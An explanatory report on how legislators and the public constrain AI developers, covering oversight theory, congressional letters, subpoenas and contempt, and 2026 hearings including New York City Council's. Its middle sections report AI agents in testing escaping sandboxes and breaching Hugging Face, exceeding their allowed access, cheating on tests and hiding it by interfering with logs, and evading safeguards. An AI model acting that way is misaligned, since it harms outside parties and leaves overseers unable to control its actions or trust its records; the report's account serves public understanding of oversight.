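# How legislators and the public can constrain AI developers: votes, hearings and public pressure

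## What legislative oversight is and how it reaches a private AI developer

Legislative oversight is a legislature's monitoring and questioning of outside bodies in order to make, check or change law. In the United States, those bodies are usually federal agencies. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026), a handbook for members of Congress and their staff, uses political scientist Joel Aberbach's definition of oversight as Congress's review of what departments, agencies and commissions do, and of the programs they run, during and after those programs. The practice is nearly as old as Congress. After General Arthur St. Clair lost a battle in November 1791, the House of Representatives set up a special committee to investigate and asked President Washington's administration for testimony and papers. Washington cooperated, but held that a president may withhold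 papers whose release would harm the public. Both positions still shape how Congress and presidents deal with each other.

According to the manual's introduction, its lessons also apply in general to private companies. AI developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Laws often call them "frontier developers". They are private in the sense that no government owns them, which makes them awkward to oversee.

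Oversight usually works as a chain. Voters choose legislators, who question an agency, set its budget and write the rules it works under. The agency may then change its conduct. Cameron and Gordon (2021), in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, describe how one party at each link can hold another to account because it controls rewards and penalties the other cares about, such as another term for a legislator or a larger budget for an agency head. Information asymmetry weakens every link, because the overseen body knows things its overseers do not. Few voters have time to look up how their representative voted, and fewer still can judge whether a given law helped them, while legislators have similar trouble keeping track of agencies and judging their work.

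Political scientists disagree about how well legislative oversight works even for government agencies. Some conclude that Congress on balance controls its agencies, and others that its influence is weak. *Efficacy of Congressional Oversight* describes the debate as unresolved "after decades of research". *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) takes a position between the two, concluding from its models that legislators can cope with officials who know more than they do, but only under certain conditions. Where those conditions fail, delegating a decision amounts to giving up control of it. Oversight of agencies is therefore an uncertain standard for judging oversight of AI developers.

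### Police patrols and fire alarms

Most writing on oversight uses the distinction between "police patrols" and "fire alarms" from *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984). In police-patrol oversight, Congress examines a sample of an agency's activities without waiting for complaints. It hopes to catch violations and to discourage others by being seen to look. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of yearly budget hearings, where subcommittees question agency leaders about performance and plans.

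In fire-alarm oversight, Congress does less of the monitoring itself. It sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine an agency's decisions, accuse it of straying from the law, and seek a remedy from the agency, the courts or Congress. In the manual's example, from 2014, CNN and an internal watchdog at the Department of Veterans Affairs reported long waits for care at veterans' hospitals and deaths among the people waiting. Members of both parties then investigated and passed legislation.

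McCubbins and Schwartz argued that a Congress that seldom patrols may have chosen alarms as the more sensible method, rather than neglected its job. McCubbins later restated the reasoning in *Abdication or Delegation?*, starting from legislators' wish to be re-elected. Patrolling takes time, and many of the problems it finds may matter to no constituent, so legislators gain nothing by finding them. When a complaint arrives, somebody clearly cares about the problem, others have already done the monitoring, and the legislator who fixes it can claim the credit. McCubbins also thought alarms more likely to change an agency's behaviour, since they bring penalties aimed at a particular fault. Legislators don't have to master the technical detail, because they only need enough information to infer whether the agency is serving their interests, and they can get it from staff, interest groups and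 private citizens. If that carried over to AI, a legislator's ignorance of how models work would matter less than people suppose.

But the method works only if someone outside the overseen body can see the problem and has a reason to complain. Congress arranged this for agencies through the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which requires an agency to give notice before it adopts a new policy, take comments from anyone interested, and connect its decision to the evidence. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, treats such duties as the law's long-standing answer to the dilemma that governing complicated technology takes experts, whose work outsiders cannot easily follow. Outsiders can instead inspect the experts' records and stated reasons.

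Cameron and Gordon call the person who watches and complains a "sentinel", and they list several ways sentinels fail. A sentinel with a personal stake reports selectively, much as students protest low grades but never undeserved high ones. One with extreme views may sound the alarm so often that the overseer stops listening. In their own model, which deals with elections, if the audience cannot check a claim with almost no effort, the accused can call it fake and many people will disregard it. Even an alarm that everyone believes does not force anyone to act. Hall and Miler (2008) pointed out that individual legislators decide whether to step in, and that scholars know far less about those decisions than about the procedures that surround them.

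### Where a private company breaks the chain

According to Magazinnik's MIT lecture notes, *Introduction to the American Political Process*, the 1984 argument assumes that executive agencies act on behalf of Congress and under its authority. An AI developer does not act for Congress. Congress did not create OpenAI, does not fund it (though federal agencies may pay it as customers) and cannot dismiss its chief executive. Even the intelligence agencies, the usual comparison for a powerful body that works in secret, depend on Congress for their budgets.

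The loss is larger than it first looks, because most of the force of oversight lies in penalties that Congress rarely has to use. McCubbins calls them "the big club behind the door", a phrase from the political scientist Barry Weingast. Congress can refuse money for a proposal or abolish a program, and officials who push too far may end their careers. Knowing this, they trim their plans in advance. A company has far fewer of these penalties to anticipate. The main one left is a new law, and McCubbins explains why passing one is hard even when the target is an agency. Both chambers must agree and the president must sign, unless Congress has the larger majorities needed to override a veto, so an agency can escape if it keeps the House, the Senate or the president on its side. The same requirements protect a company, which may also spend money on lobbyists and elections.

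Information is scarcer too. Outsiders can use a released model, test it and complain about it, but they can't do this with models that a company runs only for its own purposes. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that regulators must rely on what the company chooses to disclose about which internal systems exist, what they can do and how it uses them. A regulator often has to know that a system exists before it has the authority to ask about it. Two states have passed laws that begin to address this. New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to identify themselves to a state office and renew the filing every two years, and both that act and California's SB 53 provide for quarterly confidential summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use. Nothing comparable to the Administrative Procedure Act opens a developer's decisions to the general public.

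Patrols would remove the need for a sentinel, but they are hard to run. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) acknowledges that government institutes in Britain and the United States already do useful testing of models before release. But it questions whether governments could do most of the inspection, because the systems change quickly, the work takes deep specialist knowledge, and inspectors would need extended access to details that companies keep private. It prefers private auditors under public supervision. Under that arrangement, the auditors would patrol instead of the legislature, on terms the legislature sets.

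Legislators and voters still have several ways to influence such a company. Some affect it directly, while others work indirectly by changing what legislators want or fear.

| Means | What happens | How it reaches the company |
|---|---|---|
| Demands for information | A committee writes to the company, or issues a subpoena (a legally binding order to testify or hand over documents) | Directly |
| Hearings | Legislators question executives, staff and experts, usually in public | Directly, and through publicity |
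| Budgets and contracts | Congress decides what agencies may spend on supervising AI or buying it | Mostly through agencies |
| Laws | Legislators pass binding rules, often with each member's vote on record | Directly, once a law is in force |
| Elections | Voters keep or replace legislators | Through legislators |
| Campaigns | Constituents press their legislators, or press the company itself | Both ways |

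### The alarms of 2026

Events in the summer and autumn of 2026 were a rough test of the fire-alarm model. In July OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. It ran them as agents, systems that pursue a task over many steps without a person directing each one, inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The agents got out onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach 'warning shot' over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026), citing OpenAI's later report, dates the intrusion to 11 to 13 July. In that time the agents downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, told Hugging Face on 20 July and told the public on 21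 July.

In the week before OpenAI's announcement, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI system had carried out an attack on it from start to finish (Gokmen, 2026, *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing, carried out cyberattack*). One of its founders later wrote that the company had suspected a leading AI laboratory because the attacker was so sophisticated. Hugging Face could see the break-in but could not say who was responsible, which the public learned from OpenAI.

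OpenAI used the model that caused most of the damage only internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* raises concerns about this kind of case. OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, also described two earlier incidents. Agents found an unexpected way to communicate with one another in May and caused an outage in an internal system in early July.

Anthropic made a similar disclosure that summer. The two companies announced about a week apart that their models had escaped from test environments and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026), which carries an Associated Press report. Both said they were pausing some evaluations while they added monitoring and safeguards.

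By the theory's standards, these were loud alarms. Hugging Face had suffered real harm, and OpenAI had admitted its role, so nobody could dismiss the story as invented. Yet on 30 July, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* (Branch, 2026) found that the breach had not yet prompted significant oversight by Congress. Branch works for Public Citizen, an advocacy group that wants stricter regulation, and may have used a demanding standard for "significant". Six House members from both parties did propose a bill on security audits in July, and several lawmakers wrote to OpenAI in the weeks that followed.

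On Tuesday 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and explained why on X. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. The posts accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and said that some people working on AI believed it could threaten human life by the end of the decade. The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Two Anthropic researchers publicly agreed. One of them, Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within ten years at more than 10%. International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* notes that Hubinger also stressed that current models pose a relatively low risk.

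Congress reacted within a day. On 9 September Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that a subcommittee Hawley leads was investigating the Hugging Face breach. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, questioned Altman about it in a separate letter. The Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, a republished Wall Street Journal article, reports that dozens of lawmakers are promoting new proposals, from a federal AI regulator to a special session of Congress. Three House Democrats asked the Speaker to cancel a planned recess until the House had passed AI measures, according to TRT Haber's *ABD Temsilciler Meclisinde yapay zekaya ilişkin endişeler nedeniyle oturumların sürdürülmesi çağrısı*. The response was broader than the one to earlier warnings from AI company staff, according to a Reuters report in the Sowetan,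 and drew in legislators who do not often take a forceful part in AI debates.

The resignation prompted more legislators to act than the breach had, even though Coxon's posts were mainly about the companies' motives and their employees' beliefs, while the July disclosures concerned an actual attack. In the 1984 account, legislators respond to what their constituents have noticed. This may explain the difference, since a very large number of people had noticed the resignation by 9 September. The letters fit this explanation, because Hawley and Blumenthal used the public attention to ask about the July breach. Other causes are hard to rule out. Blumenthal was also following up newer reports that OpenAI's agents had tried to evade safeguards more widely, and the midterm elections were eight weeks away.

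The weaknesses that Cameron and Gordon describe showed up within days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, called Coxon's posts "highly concerning" on television. Cruz and David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, both shared posts asking whether Coxon had coordinated with nonprofits that give to liberal causes. Coxon said the decision to leave was personal. Sceptics also argued that talk of extinction is a way of making AI products seem all-powerful, which Coxon denied too. Outsiders cannot easily check what an AI company's staff privately believe, so agreement from two colleagues who still worked there was probably the best corroboration available.

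These alarms all came from within the industry, raised by the company that the agents attacked, the two developers whose models had escaped, and current or recently departed Anthropic researchers. No congressional committee discovered the breach itself. Branch told Common Dreams, a progressive news site, that the United States has no agency capable of investigating a serious AI incident. Without one, Congress knew little more than what OpenAI, Anthropic and a few of their employees chose to tell it, and the companies decided when it learned of the July attack.

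In *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, Solender (2026) quoted a House Democrat on 11 September as saying, "We should absolutely act, and act with urgency". But the Wall Street Journal's reporters saw little sign that a gridlocked Congress would pass the first federal law governing AI models. Paul Williams, director of the think tank Center for Public Enterprise, had checked the calendar of the Senate committee responsible for technology policy and found no hearings on AI scheduled for the next four months.

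## How a legislature compels a company to answer: letters, subpoenas and contempt

In the summer of 2026, members of Congress mostly sent AI developers requests, which a company can legally ignore. Congress can also force an answer, but it usually starts with a private meeting and escalates in steps, in rare cases as far as contempt, the offence of defying a subpoena. The Congressional Research Service describes informal, voluntary contacts as the larger and mostly unseen part of congressional investigations. Committees prefer them because they are quicker and people often hand over at least some of what a committee wants.

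| Step | Who can take it | What the company risks by refusing | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private meeting | Any legislator | Nothing in law | Up to the company |
| Letter | Any legislator | Bad publicity, and a stronger demand if the sender has a committee behind them | Two to three weeks' notice in the 2026 cases |
| Invitation to a hearing | Usually a committee chair | An empty chair in public, then perhaps a subpoena | About three weeks in New York City's case |
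| Transcribed interview | Committee members or staff | A subpoena | By agreement |
| Subpoena | In most House committees, the chair alone; in most Senate committees, the chair with the senior minority member's consent | Contempt | One week's notice in New York City's case |
| Contempt | Usually the full House or Senate | A fine and up to a year in prison, or a court order to comply | Months or years |

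### Requests that a company can refuse

A private meeting doesn't commit the company or the legislators to anything. In June 2026 Sam Altman went to Washington and told Congress to fund AI testing instead of making companies seek approval for their models. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, called their meeting very good and productive, according to The Next Web's *House Democrats want AI CEOs under oath*. A company can also delay meetings. Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed conversations with House members about the Hugging Face breach.

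A letter at least puts the questions on record. On 10 August Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, sent three letters. One was a request to Johnson for public hearings at which the chief executives of the largest AI companies would testify under oath. The others went to OpenAI, with 29 signatures, and to Anthropic, with 22. The OpenAI letter had 23 numbered questions and a deadline of 24 August. Some questions were routine, such as when the testing began and when OpenAI could have stopped the incident. Others concerned things only OpenAI could know, including how often in the past year an internally deployed model had acted outside its boundaries, whether any model had left instructions to help later copies escape, and what OpenAI still did not understand about the incident. The members also asked for the logs, the machine records of what the agents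 had done.

None of this bound either company, because Republicans controlled the House and Casar's signatories were Democrats. Each chamber delegates its power to investigate to committees, and the majority party's chairs schedule the hearings and control the subpoenas. Minority members can write to a company, publish the letter and complain about the reply, but even 29 of them together cannot compel an answer.

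OpenAI missed the deadline and supplied part of the material on 31 August. According to *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026), both companies replied to the letters but neither released its logs. Anthropic did not fully answer most of the questions, including how often its internally deployed models had acted outside their containers and which internal systems a compromised model could reach. Casar called both replies insufficient and set a new deadline of 15 September, which he again had no means of enforcing.

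By Casar's account, OpenAI's reply to the letters revealed significant security errors by the company and by outside software it relied on, including improper sandboxing. Companies may also answer a minority with the next election in mind, since the people signing the letters could be running the committees afterward. Casar's colleagues kept writing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that twenty House Democrats asked Altman in late October to protect whistleblowers and to keep OpenAI's model pause in place until independent oversight existed.

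Senator Josh Hawley's letter of 9 September looked similar, with 16 questions over six pages and documents due by 1 October. But Hawley belonged to the majority and chaired the subcommittee investigating the breach, and a chair can hold a hearing whether or not the company cooperates. He asked OpenAI why it had kept testing after it saw signs of rogue behaviour, and asked it to disclose every incident since its founding in which its agents had compromised a test environment or an outside system.

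Much of the letter drew on an assessment by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies AI models. OpenAI had let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spend six days at the company examining what the agents did. Casar had already objected that access for "hand-picked investigators" was no substitute for releasing the records. Hawley complained that the researchers could not query the internal model involved in 95% of the attack activity, and that OpenAI had redacted important details about it. He also accused OpenAI of knowing about the rogue behaviour and letting the tests continue. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) notes that METR had not determined when OpenAI became aware of it. OpenAI held the internal messages and logs that could settle the question.

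In its first public response, reported in ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026), OpenAI said it had already investigated thoroughly and published a detailed report. Mother Jones, whose parent organization is suing OpenAI over copyright, thought the company was unlikely to comply with Hawley, given how it had treated earlier requests from House members, and called the investigation a mild concession to public anger. Hawley had more leverage than Casar, so that record is only a rough guide.

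The subcommittee held its hearing on 30 September. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) cites Hawley as saying that Altman declined an invitation to testify. The senators heard instead from METR's president, Chris Painter; a law professor; an industrial security executive; the head of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception; and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Painter could describe what the agents had done. OpenAI had launched about 10,000 of them, around 1,200 had joined a shared message board, and roughly 700 had taken part in compromising Hugging Face. They had found ways to cheat on their tests and then spent days trying to hide it, partly by interfering with logs. But no witness could speak for OpenAI's executives about what they had known and when.

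Hawley used the session to promote a bill that would make companies liable for agents they design recklessly. The session ended without agreement on next steps, according to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026). The documents were due the next day. It is unclear what OpenAI supplied or whether Hawley then sought a subpoena.

### Interviews behind closed doors

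A committee can propose a transcribed interview as a step between an invitation and a subpoena. Members or staff question the witness in private, and a stenographer takes down every word. The witness can say no. In November 2026, three House committees had one of these interviews scheduled with Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. A deposition is a more formal version, taken under oath, and a committee can back it with a subpoena. In the Congress of 2025 and 2026, nearly every standing House committee could order depositions, but only some Senate committees could.

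Private questioning suits a technical subject. Committee lawyers can spend hours on details that would use up a senator's few minutes at a public hearing, and the Congressional Research Service suggests that witnesses may be more candid. Staff can also find out before a hearing who knows the answers.

Under federal law, anyone who makes a wilfully false statement in a committee's investigation can face up to five years in prison, even if they answered voluntarily and were not under oath. A separate law covers anyone who corruptly obstructs a committee's inquiry, for instance by destroying or concealing documents. These laws give Hawley's letter some force that Casar's probably lacked. The false-statement law covers investigations under the authority of a committee, subcommittee or office of Congress, and Hawley's was plainly one. A false reply to a group of minority members writing on their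 own behalf would be harder to prosecute under that law.

### Who can issue a subpoena, and about what

In most House committees, the chair can issue a subpoena alone, usually after notifying or consulting the ranking member, the senior member from the minority party. In the Senate, only the chairs of the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee and its Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations can issue one without the ranking member's consent. Hawley chairs a different subcommittee of that committee, so to subpoena Altman he would apparently have needed either the agreement of Andy Kim, its ranking Democrat, or help from the full committee's chair. Kim had called for faster action on AI at the hearing, so his consent may have been easy to get.

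The Constitution does not mention congressional investigations. The Supreme Court inferred the power to investigate from Congress's job of making laws, and in *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927) upheld its use against a private citizen, the brother of a former attorney general. Because the power comes from lawmaking, a committee can compel evidence only for a legislative purpose. In *Watkins v. United States* (1957) the Court held that Congress may not expose private affairs merely "for the sake of exposure". Congress also cannot use subpoenas to put someone on trial.

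In practice the test is easy to meet. In *Eastland v. United States Servicemen's Fund* (1975), the Court said Congress's power to investigate is as broad as its power to legislate and spend. It accepted that some lines of inquiry will lead nowhere, and it did not require investigators to predict a result. Courts also decline to examine legislators' motives, so a senator's angry remarks about a company would not normally invalidate a subpoena. A committee investigating how AI developers test dangerous models should pass the test easily, since Congress could plainly legislate on the subject and Hawley had already outlined a bill.

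A company might do better by challenging the committee's jurisdiction. In *United States v. Rumely* (1953), the Court threw out a contempt conviction because the committee had gone beyond the subject its chamber had assigned to it. Hawley's subcommittee covers disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census, so a lawyer for OpenAI could question whether AI agents fall within its remit. Hawley could probably answer by pointing to the hearing's title, which referred to securing the homeland against AI agent attacks. A committee must also be able to explain how each question relates to its inquiry if a witness objects. The Court overturned the conviction in *Watkins* because the committee had not made that clear.

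The recipient of a subpoena generally cannot ask a court to cancel it. To object, the recipient must refuse to comply, wait for the legislature to act against them, and raise their objections then. This puts pressure on a cautious company, which has to risk contempt to find out whether its legal argument works. If the committee instead subpoenas a third party that holds the records, the company can sue that third party to stop it from complying. This could easily come up with AI, since Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all used the same outside firm, Irregular, for security testing, and a committee that wanted test records might go to Irregular first.

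### What a private witness can withhold

The Fifth Amendment lets people refuse to incriminate themselves before a congressional committee, but corporations have no such right. Altman could refuse to answer a question on this ground, but OpenAI could not use it to withhold the company's logs. The amendment does not protect the contents of a document just because they are incriminating. There is a narrow exception for individuals when handing over papers would itself be evidence, for example by revealing to a committee that the papers exist.

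An executive could quite plausibly refuse to answer questions after an incident like the Hugging Face breach. A witness needs only a reasonable belief that the answer could help a prosecutor, and does not have to admit to a crime. Hawley has argued that existing federal hacking laws should apply to AI companies, and on 29 September an advocacy group sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. Congress can get around a refusal by offering immunity. If a majority of the chamber or two-thirds of the committee votes for it, a court can order the witness to testify. Prosecutors then cannot use the testimony or anything they learn from it, except to prosecute perjury or contempt. The committee must first give ten days' notice to the attorney general, who can ask for another twenty. Legislators may therefore have to choose between hearing what an executive knows and avoiding obstacles to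 a prosecution.

Confidential communications with lawyers are less securely protected. Courts protect them under judge-made law, which committees have long held cannot limit a power that comes from the Constitution. Committees decide case by case whether to accept a claim of privilege, weighing their need for the material against the harm of disclosure. In *Trump v. Mazars* (2020), the Supreme Court remarked that people who receive congressional subpoenas have long been understood to keep these privileges. The Congressional Research Service doubts that the Court meant to create a legal duty to honor them, although some lawyers read the remark that way. If an AI developer had its lawyers run the internal investigation after a breach, the company might be able to claim privilege over the most useful account of what went wrong.

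A committee could in principle demand a company's trade secrets, including details of how a model works or how the company trained it. Companies sometimes refuse Congress by citing the Trade Secrets Act, which makes it a crime for federal officials to reveal confidential business information without authority. But the Congressional Research Service finds nothing in the act's history to suggest that Congress meant it to apply to itself. Courts have also ruled that a law against public disclosure does not justify withholding documents from Congress, because giving them to a committee is not the same as giving them to the public.

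Companies still have a practical reason to worry, because a committee that receives confidential material in closed session can release it by majority vote. Committees and companies tend to settle these disputes by negotiating. The committee may accept redactions, or send what staff call a "friendly subpoena", which a willing company requests so that it has legal cover to hand over material it promised others it would keep private.

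### Three forms of contempt

A subpoena is worth only as much as the legislature's willingness to enforce it. Congress has three methods, and they do different things.

Criminal contempt rests on a statute of 1857. A person who wilfully defies a valid committee subpoena commits a misdemeanour, punishable by a fine and up to a year in prison. The committee reports the refusal to its chamber, the chamber normally votes, and the presiding officer sends the case to a federal prosecutor. Under the statute, the prosecutor must then take the case to a grand jury, but the executive branch has repeatedly claimed the right to decide whether to do so, mostly in cases about its own officials. Criminal contempt is also a poor way to get information, because it punishes the witness for refusing, and a convicted witness may still never hand over the documents.

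Civil enforcement aims to obtain the information. The chamber authorizes a lawsuit asking a federal court to declare that the recipient must comply, and anyone who defies the resulting order is in contempt of court. Since 1978, a statute has given the federal district court in Washington jurisdiction over the Senate's suits. It excludes officials who assert a governmental privilege, so it fits private witnesses best. The House has no equivalent statute but has sued anyway, and in 2020 the federal appeals court in Washington confirmed that it has standing to bring such cases. That litigation settled without resolving whether the House also needs a statute authorizing it to sue, so that question is still open.

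The House or Senate can use inherent contempt without prosecutors or judges. The chamber sends its own Sergeant at Arms to arrest the person, holds a hearing, and can detain them until they comply or that Congress ends. Neither chamber appears to have done this since the 1930s. The threat still had some use during the Watergate investigation, when Senator Sam Ervin raised it to get White House aides to testify.

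The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations subpoenaed Carl Ferrer, who ran the classified-advertising website Backpage, as part of an investigation into sex trafficking. Ferrer skipped a hearing in November 2015 and withheld documents, citing the First Amendment among other grounds. In March 2016 the Senate voted 96 to 0 to sue him. That August, about ten months after the subpoena, a federal judge rejected his objections and ordered him to comply. The subcommittee used the documents in a January 2017 report, which concluded that Backpage had edited advertisements to conceal signs of crime. Ferrer attended a hearing that month but refused to answer questions, this time citing the Fifth Amendment. He pleaded guilty to federal charges in 2018.

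The other was Ralph de la Torre, chief executive of Steward Health Care, a hospital chain that went bankrupt in 2024. De la Torre ignored a Senate committee's subpoena to testify that September. Within two weeks the Senate voted unanimously to refer the case for criminal prosecution. According to the Congressional Research Service, it also approved a civil enforcement action. De la Torre left the company days later, and that Congress ended without his testimony. The Senate moved much faster than it had against Backpage, but the Backpage case produced the evidence. Backpage is therefore the more encouraging precedent for a committee that wants an AI developer's logs and can wait most of a year.

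A committee can also lose a contempt vote in its own chamber. In 1971 a House subcommittee subpoenaed unused film from a CBS documentary about the Pentagon, and the network's president, Frank Stanton, refused to supply it. The subcommittee voted unanimously for contempt, and the full committee agreed by 25 to 13. After several members warned about the effect on the press, the House sent the matter back to the committee. An AI developer could not make the same argument about journalism, but one with enough allies in both parties might still be able to stop a contempt vote.

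### New York City, from invitation to testimony

In the autumn of 2026 the New York City Council, seemingly a much weaker opponent than Congress, got testimony from five AI developers within about a month of asking. Between 15 and 17 September its Speaker, Julie Menin, invited the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXAI (formed when SpaceX merged with Elon Musk's xAI) by letter to a hearing of all 51 council members on 5 October. *'These firms owe it to the public'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Meta agreed to come, and that Google and Anthropic declined by the Council's deadline of 25 September.

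Menin then authorized subpoenas for every company except Meta, to be served starting at nine on Monday morning. On Sunday, OpenAI and Google agreed to appear, and Anthropic gave in late that night. SpaceXAI did not reply, so the Council served it on Monday. It was the first time Menin had used the subpoena power, according to *The City Council has subpoenaed Elon Musk’s SpaceXAI* (Tissera, 2026).

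The threat of a subpoena is the most likely reason three companies agreed over a single weekend. They were also under unusual public scrutiny after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and may have wanted to look cooperative, but that had been true all month. The Council had also prepared a legal basis for its investigation. A letter setting out the scope said the investigation would assess whether AI risks "warrant immediate legislative action to protect New Yorkers". The Council had also published a set of AI bills, so a company would have struggled to argue that the inquiry had nothing to do with lawmaking.

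OpenAI's agreement came three days before the Senate hearing that Altman skipped. The contrast makes the Council look slightly more effective than it was, because Hawley had invited Altman himself, while the Council accepted less senior people. OpenAI sent Morgan Dwyer, its head of policy development and operations. Google and Meta also sent policy staff, and Anthropic sent Logan Graham, who leads the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities.

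All four testified under oath at a session lasting nearly ten hours. Menin asked them to quantify the risk of a catastrophe, concluded that none of them could, and called their answers "troubling at best", according to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own adversary’ in NYC hearing* (2026). Menin also asked them to promise, under oath, not to release a model that failed an internal or outside safety test.

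SpaceXAI answered the New York City Council's subpoena with a letter saying that it wanted to work with the city but would not attend the hearing, according to CBS News' *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing*. The Council cannot itself jail anyone for refusing to comply, but it can ask the New York State Supreme Court, which is a trial court despite its name, to order compliance. After the hearing, the Council formally notified SpaceXAI that it would do so. The company then asked for a meeting and agreed to testify, according to Swissinfo's *SpaceX testifica ante el Concejo Municipal de Nueva York*. TVN24's *Wezwali firmę Muska. SpaceX będzie tłumaczyć się z AI* reports that the company agreed two days after the Council's announcement.

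On 16 October Gabriela Castillo Madrid, SpaceXAI's senior manager of global government affairs, appeared by video before the Council's Committee on Technology. So did Devin Kim, a former employee who alleges being fired for raising safety concerns about the company's chatbot, Grok. Kim testified that only three of about 200 technical employees had worked on AI safety training. Castillo Madrid testified to knowing nothing about the dismissal or the allegations. Menin then demonstrated that Grok could produce a sexualized image of Menin within seconds. Castillo Madrid replied that the safety team could look into that incident but did not directly address the images, according to BKReader's *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI*.

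Menin called the testimony unacceptable and, according to Swissinfo's *Nueva York considera «inaceptables» las explicaciones de SpaceX*, not credible. The Council had called for Musk or another representative, which let the company choose someone who could truthfully say they did not know about the main allegation. This would have been harder if the Council had demanded documents or a named member of the safety team. Even so, the Council got sworn statements 18 days after serving the subpoena, without a judge having to rule, and it can check them against what it learns later.

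### What changes on 3 January 2027

In 2026, the members of Congress who most wanted to question AI companies mostly lacked the power to make them answer. Many will gain it on 3 January, when the new Congress meets and Democrats, who won both chambers in the November midterms, take control of the committees. Casar and the other signatories of the August letters will be in the majority, although any who do not chair a committee will still have to persuade someone who does. Hawley will be in the minority. A new chair can take up the OpenAI investigation or drop it, and Hawley will be able to write letters about it but not compel answers on his own.

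*Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) contains a running list of the investigations that lawmakers have promised, in categories that include AI companies, data centers and Musk's businesses. The newest entries, from late November, are about Nvidia. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, promised a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation" of Nvidia and of the Commerce Department under Howard Lutnick. Senator Chuck Schumer made a similar promise. Senator Elizabeth Warren said that Nvidia's executives and board owed Congress answers about export controls, and Senator Ruben Gallego wanted to know who had traded its shares before the company reinstated Huang. Several Republicans also demanded explanations, so these inquiries may not divide neatly by party.

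If a Democratic committee held an AI executive in criminal contempt, President Trump's Justice Department would decide whether to prosecute, and his administration has mostly opposed tighter regulation of AI. Civil lawsuits avoid that problem. A House chair can usually issue a subpoena alone but would have no statute to rely on in a suit to enforce it. A statute does support Senate suits, but most Senate chairs need a Republican's consent to issue a subpoena. Under current rules, only the chairs of the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee and the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, which pursued Backpage, can subpoena a company without the minority's agreement and then use that statute to enforce the subpoena.

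## What hearings achieve

A hearing at which an executive testifies can extract facts, put commitments on the record, draw public attention to a problem or prepare a law. It can do one of these well and fail at the rest, so each claimed effect needs its own evidence.

| What a hearing can do | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|
| Extract facts | A witness discloses something that was not already public and that others can check |
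| Put commitments on the record | A witness makes a promise that the company could clearly break, and somebody later checks |
| Draw public attention | Coverage or opinion shifts after the hearing by more than it was already shifting |
| Prepare a law | Testimony shapes a committee's report or a bill, ideally one that passes |

The last two are hard to establish, because committees tend to hold hearings on subjects that are already in the news. If a scandal leads to both a hearing and a law, the law might have passed without the hearing.

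### Do hearings change anyone's conduct?

Most studies of hearings test whether the people Congress questions behave better afterwards, and nearly all of them cover government agencies. Feinstein (2018), in *Congress in the Administrative State*, collected 14,431 "infractions" by US agencies from 1991 to 2012, meaning problems criticized by inspectors general, by the Government Accountability Office (Congress's auditor) or in editorials in the *New York Times* and *Wall Street Journal*. Feinstein checked whether a committee held a hearing on each problem within a year, and whether the same agency drew criticism for the same kind of problem in the year after that.

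Judging a hearing's effect only by what happens afterwards would be misleading, as one of Feinstein's examples shows. In 2000, after failed Firestone tyres had caused more than 100 deaths, Congress ordered the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration to build a system for collecting data on vehicle defects. The agency was slow, and legislators criticized it at a hearing in 2002. Nine months later, it had finished the first phase. But legislators at the same hearing complained about an overdue rule on tyre-pressure warnings, which the agency still had not completed in September 2004. The agency fixed a third problem, inconsistent decisions about recalls, without any pressure from a hearing.

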